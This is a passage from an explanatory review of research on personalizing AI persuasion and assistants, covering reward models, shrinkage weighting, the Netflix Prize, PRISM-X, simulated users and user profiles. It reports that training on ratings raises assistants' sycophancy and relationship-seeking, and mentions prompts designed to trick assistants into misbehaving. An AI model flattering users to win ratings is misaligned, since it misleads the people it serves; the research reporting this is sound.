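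The researchers also disagree about what a null result means. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that it is more useful to ask which personalization method helps most, and by how much, than whether personalization can help, because a persuader who may tailor messages always has more options than one who may not. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, likewise accept that better models or methods might succeed where theirs failed. This is the same point as ψ never being negative in theory, and it leaves open whether anyone can find a tailoring rule good enough to be worth its cost.

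### Donations, petitions and repeated advice

Most of these persuasion experiments measured opinions or intentions, which may be poor guides to what people do. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) let people give away a real ten-cent bonus. In two experiments with 658 and 642 participants, each person read six posts from cancer charities, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5. The tailored posts addressed one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity, so the tailoring was also closer to modeling a group than to modeling one person.

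Tailored posts raised no more than generic ones in the first experiment. In the second, each tailored post received an average of 13.7% of the bonus and each generic post 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Because donations to all six posts came out of the same ten cents, the result shows that people preferred tailored appeals, but not that tailoring would increase total donations. Participants in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts as equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, so the ratings alone would not have revealed a benefit.

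Other work has found the same gap between what people report and what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy without consistently changing donations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on experiments with 14,779 British adults. Conversations with AI made people on average 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the effects on opinions were almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the effects on signing. Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the second experiment, with eight strategies, also found no clear relationship.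 Prompting the AI to use facts was one of the best ways to change opinions but the least effective at getting signatures.

The petition study didn't test personalization, so the 0.43-point effect on opinions may not apply to behavior. In that study, the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among those who did. A campaign could use that difference to decide whom to contact, even if the same message works best for everyone.

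In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people noticed when a chatbot was personalized, but the personalization didn't make them feel closer to it or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a final task. The study had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, which might be more informative than a short list of facts about the person. Another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person, and a third had no personal information.

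After the first day, both personalized groups reported being less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without personalization, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalize may have put people off. Willingness rose in all three groups over the week, fastest among people whose chatbot had the questionnaire, which narrowed the gap. A single conversation can therefore mislead us about how people respond to a personalized assistant. But even five days of memory gave the chatbot no clear advantage in persuading people to follow its advice.

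## AI assistants that learn each user's preferences

An assistant only has to learn which replies a user already prefers, whereas a persuader has to change what someone thinks. The assistant may also have months of conversations to learn from. Even so, most of the measured improvement has come from training on all users' ratings together. A user's own ratings have added little, partly because it takes many of them to distinguish a lasting preference from chance.

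### One reward model for everyone

Developers commonly train assistants by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare pairs of replies, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred replies higher scores. The assistant then learns to write replies that score well. The usual reward model assumes that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1.4 means about 80%.

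This model has no information about who is rating. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information *hidden context*. Their example is an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and don't want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If mentioning the grants makes 80% of raters one unit worse off and the other 20% ten units better off, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But raters prefer the answer without the grants in four out of five comparisons, so the model scores the answer that mentions them 1.4 lower, and the assistant learns to leave them out.

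When there are many possible replies, this kind of training ranks them by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that a reply wins against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this. They also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because comparisons show which reply people prefer but not how strongly. Pooling people's comparisons doesn't distort the ranking if disagreement acts like random noise that affects every reply equally.

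Even without knowing who disagreed, a developer can reduce the damage by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Scoring each reply by the low end of its range cut that rate to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

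For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models and rated the replies. Even people who asked the same controversial question, such as whether God exists, preferred different answers. If Americans in the study saw the most popular model beside three others chosen at random, it would be their favorite only 45% of the time.

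Some of that disagreement is chance. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the same people returned two years later and rated and ranked four conversations at a time. Their ratings and rankings agreed on the favorite in only 68.8% of cases, so an assistant that treated every rating as a fact about the user would learn a lot of noise.

### How much weight one person's ratings deserve

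Suppose people's true preferences vary around a known population average with variance t², and each rating adds noise with variance s². Predicting the population average for everyone has an expected squared error of t². Using the average of a person's own n ratings has an error of s²/n, so the personal average is better once

n > s²/t²

A mixture is better than either. If the personal average gets weight w and the population average gets 1 − w, the expected squared error is

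w² × s²/n + (1 − w)² × t²

which is smallest when

w = n / (n + s²/t²)

With s² = 4 and t² = 1, the personal average needs more than four ratings to win:

| Ratings from the person | Error of population average | Error of personal average | Best weight on the person | Error of best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.20 |
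| 36 | 1 | 0.11 | 90% | 0.10 |

If someone's 16 ratings average two points above everyone else's, the best guess is that their true preference is 1.6 points above. Even a single rating helps a little if it gets only 20% of the weight.

The table overstates how useful personalization would feel to a user, because the next rating will also contain noise. After 16 ratings, the squared error in predicting the next one falls from 5 to 4.2, which lowers the typical error by 8%.

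An assistant must also learn several preferences for each user. A user may like short answers, dislike jokes and want sources for medical claims but not for recipes. If 40 comparisons are split evenly among eight preferences, each gets five, and the best weight to give the person's own data falls from 91% to 56%. Personalization methods therefore try to describe people with as few numbers as possible.

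### What the Netflix Prize measured

Recommender systems had to learn individual users' preferences long before chatbots did. Netflix released more than 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers, about 200 per customer, and challenged researchers to predict other ratings it had withheld. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes part of the winning entry. It starts from a baseline that doesn't account for which kinds of film a customer likes. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above the average film, and Joe rates films 0.3 stars lower than the average customer, the baseline prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

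In the simplest version, Koren multiplied a customer's average deviation by n/(n + 10) and a film's by n/(n + 25), where n is the number of ratings. This is the weighting rule from the last section, with the constants chosen by testing on held-out ratings. A customer with ten ratings was treated as half as generous or harsh as those ratings suggested.

The errors below come from Koren and from lecture slides by Althoff (2021). The last column compares each squared error with the squared error from always predicting the overall average.

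| Prediction | Typical error, in stars | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings | 1.130 | 0% |
| Customer's average | 1.065 | 11% |
| Film's average | 1.053 | 13% |
| Netflix's own system | 0.951 | 29% |
| Customer and film effects, adjusted for timing | 0.928 | 33% |
| Grand Prize | 0.856 | 43% |

A careful baseline beat Netflix's commercial system, and matching customers to films added about ten percentage points. Taste may actually contribute closer to 14 points, because the baseline's adjustment for how many films a customer rated that day seems to pick up some taste indirectly. Without that adjustment, the baseline explains 28%.

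But those points matter more than their number suggests, because Joe's harshness lowers his predicted rating for every film equally and so can't affect which film he should watch. As Koren points out, a baseline can't produce personalized recommendations, however accurate it is. Likewise, if a user rates all of an assistant's replies highly, the developer can't tell from those ratings which reply to give.

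### Five designs

| Design | What the system keeps about a user | How it affects replies |
|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt | A written description | The language model reads it before replying |
| Stored memory | Facts from earlier conversations | The system retrieves those that seem relevant |
| Learned user vector | Numbers fitted to the user's ratings | The model receives them along with each prompt |
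| Group-level model | The user's group | Everyone in the group gets the same version |
| Per-user reward model | The user's own weights on shared qualities | The system favors replies that score well for that user |

Commercial assistants mostly use profiles and memories, which need no retraining. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes a company's system that uses the group design, though to simulate people rather than assist them. The system sorts writers of public text into clusters and trains a separate add-on to a language model for each, keeping 400 that worked well enough. Add-ons trained badly on clusters whose members contradicted one another, a smaller-scale case of the hidden-context problem.

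A per-user reward model usually splits the score into a shared part and a personal part:

score for user u = features of the reply × (shared weights + personal weights of u)

Setting the personal weights to zero leaves an ordinary pooled model, so it is easy to test what they add.

### What a user's own data added

*PRISM-X* is the most direct test, because the people judging the assistants had also provided the ratings used for training. Kirk and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. One was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the other also learned a vector for each user. The full dataset has about 45 ratings per person. A third assistant got a written profile of the user in its prompt, and a fourth was the generic model. Participants didn't know which assistant was which.

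| Assistant | Favorite after one reply | Rating compared with generic, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned user vector | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three quarters of the gain in ratings came from pooled training. The user vectors added a statistically significant 1.5 points, but their advantage was borderline in first choices and not significant in final rankings. The profiles did worse than no personalization, largely because replies based on them were shorter and people preferred longer ones. Kirk and colleagues caution that profiles probably work better with stronger language models.

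One test of per-user reward models found no gain from personalization. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted shared and personal weights to data from 200 people in the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The full model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, three points more than a standard reward model, but removing the personal weights changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Restricting the test to people with at least 250 comparisons made no difference, and the personal weights didn't help on the PRISM dataset either.

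For new users, Eldagla and colleagues kept the shared weights and learned only the personal ones, from 5 to 50 comparisons. With five comparisons, predictions were 1.2 points worse than with the shared weights alone. A correctly weighted mixture shouldn't do worse on average, so the method probably gave those five comparisons too much weight. With more comparisons the difference disappeared, but adding personal weights never made predictions better than using the shared weights alone.

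The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. On artificial users with opposing tastes, a single shared direction predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. The method also recovered opposing preferences that Eldagla and colleagues had planted in the PRISM data. These results make large, simple differences between real users unlikely in these datasets, though the method could have missed weaker or more complicated ones. *PRISM-X* may have detected some of these because it retrained the whole language model instead of fitting weights to fixed features.

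The earlier success of LoRe, a per-user method from 2025, turned out to be partly due to a formatting error. Its released code stored preferred replies as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred reply by its lack of brackets. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the standard reward model. They report that the LoRe team, in private correspondence, linked the higher published figures to this bug.

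Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a benchmark where personal information should matter more. Each user has one question, up to ten relevant items from their history, and a list of things they want the answer to cover. Each question comes with two replies, one that covers the list and one written to avoid it. Four methods designed for personalization scored between 49% and 68%, depending on the subject. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72% to 76% without any user profile.

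The comparison is uneven, which may partly explain the personalized methods' poor results. These methods used a much smaller language model, and several normally learn from many questions per user. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the replies. Human raters found the rejected replies somewhat less helpful in general (about 4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.9), so a model could often choose correctly without knowing anything about the user.

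Other studies do report gains from personal reward models, and *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) offers a theory of when to expect them. Users must differ in ways that change which reply is best, as parents and others did in the second town of the vaccine example. The amount of data also matters. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests its method on PRISM users, who average six conversations each, and on Reddit annotators, who each supplied about 3,750 comparisons. Few users of an assistant would supply that many, so the paper cuts the data to between 50 and 150 comparisons per annotator to imitate realistic use.

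### Simulated users

Testing an assistant on hundreds of people is slow, so developers often have a language model play the user. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from a profile. As a group, the simulated users held their own conversations and ranked the four assistants in the same order as the real people. But they picked the matching person's favorite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. This rose to 40% when they read the real person's conversations instead of holding their own.

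Simulated users also differed from people in ways that could mislead a developer. In the version with their own conversations, they ranked the first assistant shown as the best 45% of the time and the last one 7%, while people's choices were nearly even. They flattered the assistant more, scoring 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy compared with 1.2 for people, and they avoided subjects such as abortion. In conversations with people, flattery from the user predicted more flattery from the assistant at the next turn, but in simulated conversations it predicted less. A developer relying on simulated users could miss that an assistant and its real users increasingly flatter each other.

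Better descriptions of users may make simulated users more realistic. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) describe each user in two parts, the task and the person's way of talking. A simulator plays the user from this description, another model compares the simulated conversation with the real one, and its criticisms are used to write a new description. One round raised the similarity score from 3.4 to 4.9 out of 10, and ten rounds raised it to 6.1. The researchers then trained a small model to write the improved descriptions directly. Its descriptions worked better than GPT-5.5's, carried over to new tasks, and made simulated users less like one another.

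Part of the improvement could come from the simulator copying the description, since the main test simulates the same conversation that the description summarizes. The results on new tasks are therefore more informative. But they only measure how closely the simulator resembles real users, so a developer would still need to check whether people prefer an assistant trained with the better simulator.

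Longer descriptions are not necessarily better. In marketing tasks in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026), personas with only age and gender gave 61.8% accuracy, while detailed customer profiles written by experts gave 50.7%. Adding attributes also made different personas more alike in the models' internal representations. Mehri and colleagues used the differences between simulated and real conversations to revise each description, rather than simply adding detail.

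### Flattery and wrong guesses

Training on ratings teaches an assistant to do whatever people rate highly, including flattering them. In *PRISM-X*, training on preferences raised sycophancy by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and relationship-seeking, such as acting like a friend, by 0.6. People gave higher ratings to replies with more of either trait. Among replies of equal length, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.3 points higher. These figures combine the pooled assistant with the one that had user vectors, so they show a side effect of learning from ratings, not of personalization in particular. A personal model could make the problem worse for users who especially enjoy agreement, but we can't tell from this comparison.

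User profiles can also cause errors. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had language models extract lasting facts about people from real chatbot conversations. The models often overgeneralized, for example by inferring from one translation request that someone was learning French. They also took a fictional cover letter as evidence that the user had five years of marketing experience. Human judges marked about 20% of the facts as relevant to a new reply, while the models marked 40% to 60%.

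Human judges rated 54.6% of personalized replies no better than generic ones, even when the models used only facts that human judges had approved. The judges were rating on behalf of strangers, who might have felt differently. Language models acting as judges rated the same replies higher than people did, and some rated replies higher just for mentioning a fact about the user. A company that tests personalization only with automated judges will probably overestimate its benefit.

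Demographic profiles can lead assistants to stereotype users. In *PRISM-X*, assistants given only facts such as the user's age, gender and employment got an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for assistants also given a summary of the user's stated preferences and past conversations. Reply length may explain part of that gap, but the result fits the earlier finding that language models infer too much from demographics.

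Supporters of personalization can answer that many of these errors are fixable. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to flag doubtful facts for revision, which raised the share of facts that people accepted from 58% to over 90% in a test of 250. That would prevent many false memories, though it wouldn't improve replies that use correct facts badly. Supporters can also point out that a generic assistant has side effects, such as some students never hearing about Pell Grants. Many users also want personalization. The share of *PRISM-X* participants whose description of an ideal AI included personalized guidance rose from 42% in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

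### When to ask

An assistant can often avoid these problems by asking. In the weighting rule, a direct question is an observation with less noise. If an answer has a noise variance of 0.25 instead of 4, one answer gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, as much as 16 ordinary ratings. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the chance that the assistant's best guess is right, L is the cost of a wrong guess, and c is the cost of interrupting the user. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that someone wants a recipe in metric units, and a mistake would take 30 seconds to fix. The expected loss is three seconds, less than the time it takes to answer a question, so the assistant should guess. If it is 98% sure that the person has no nut allergy, it should ask. The student assistant should likewise ask whether an applicant wants information about financial aid, because a wrong guess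 costs some students far more than the question costs anyone.

People also prefer telling an AI their preferences to having it infer them. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate personalization methods by usefulness, comfort and control. Methods based on what users deliberately say or rate averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits. Users' answers can also stay useful for a long time. When shown their own description of an ideal AI from two years earlier, 92% of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although almost half made small edits.

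Asking users what they prefer works less well when they can't describe their preferences. In the original study, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities people called important beforehand and the reasons they gave for choosing particular replies. For something like tone, an assistant may learn more by showing the user two replies and asking which is better.
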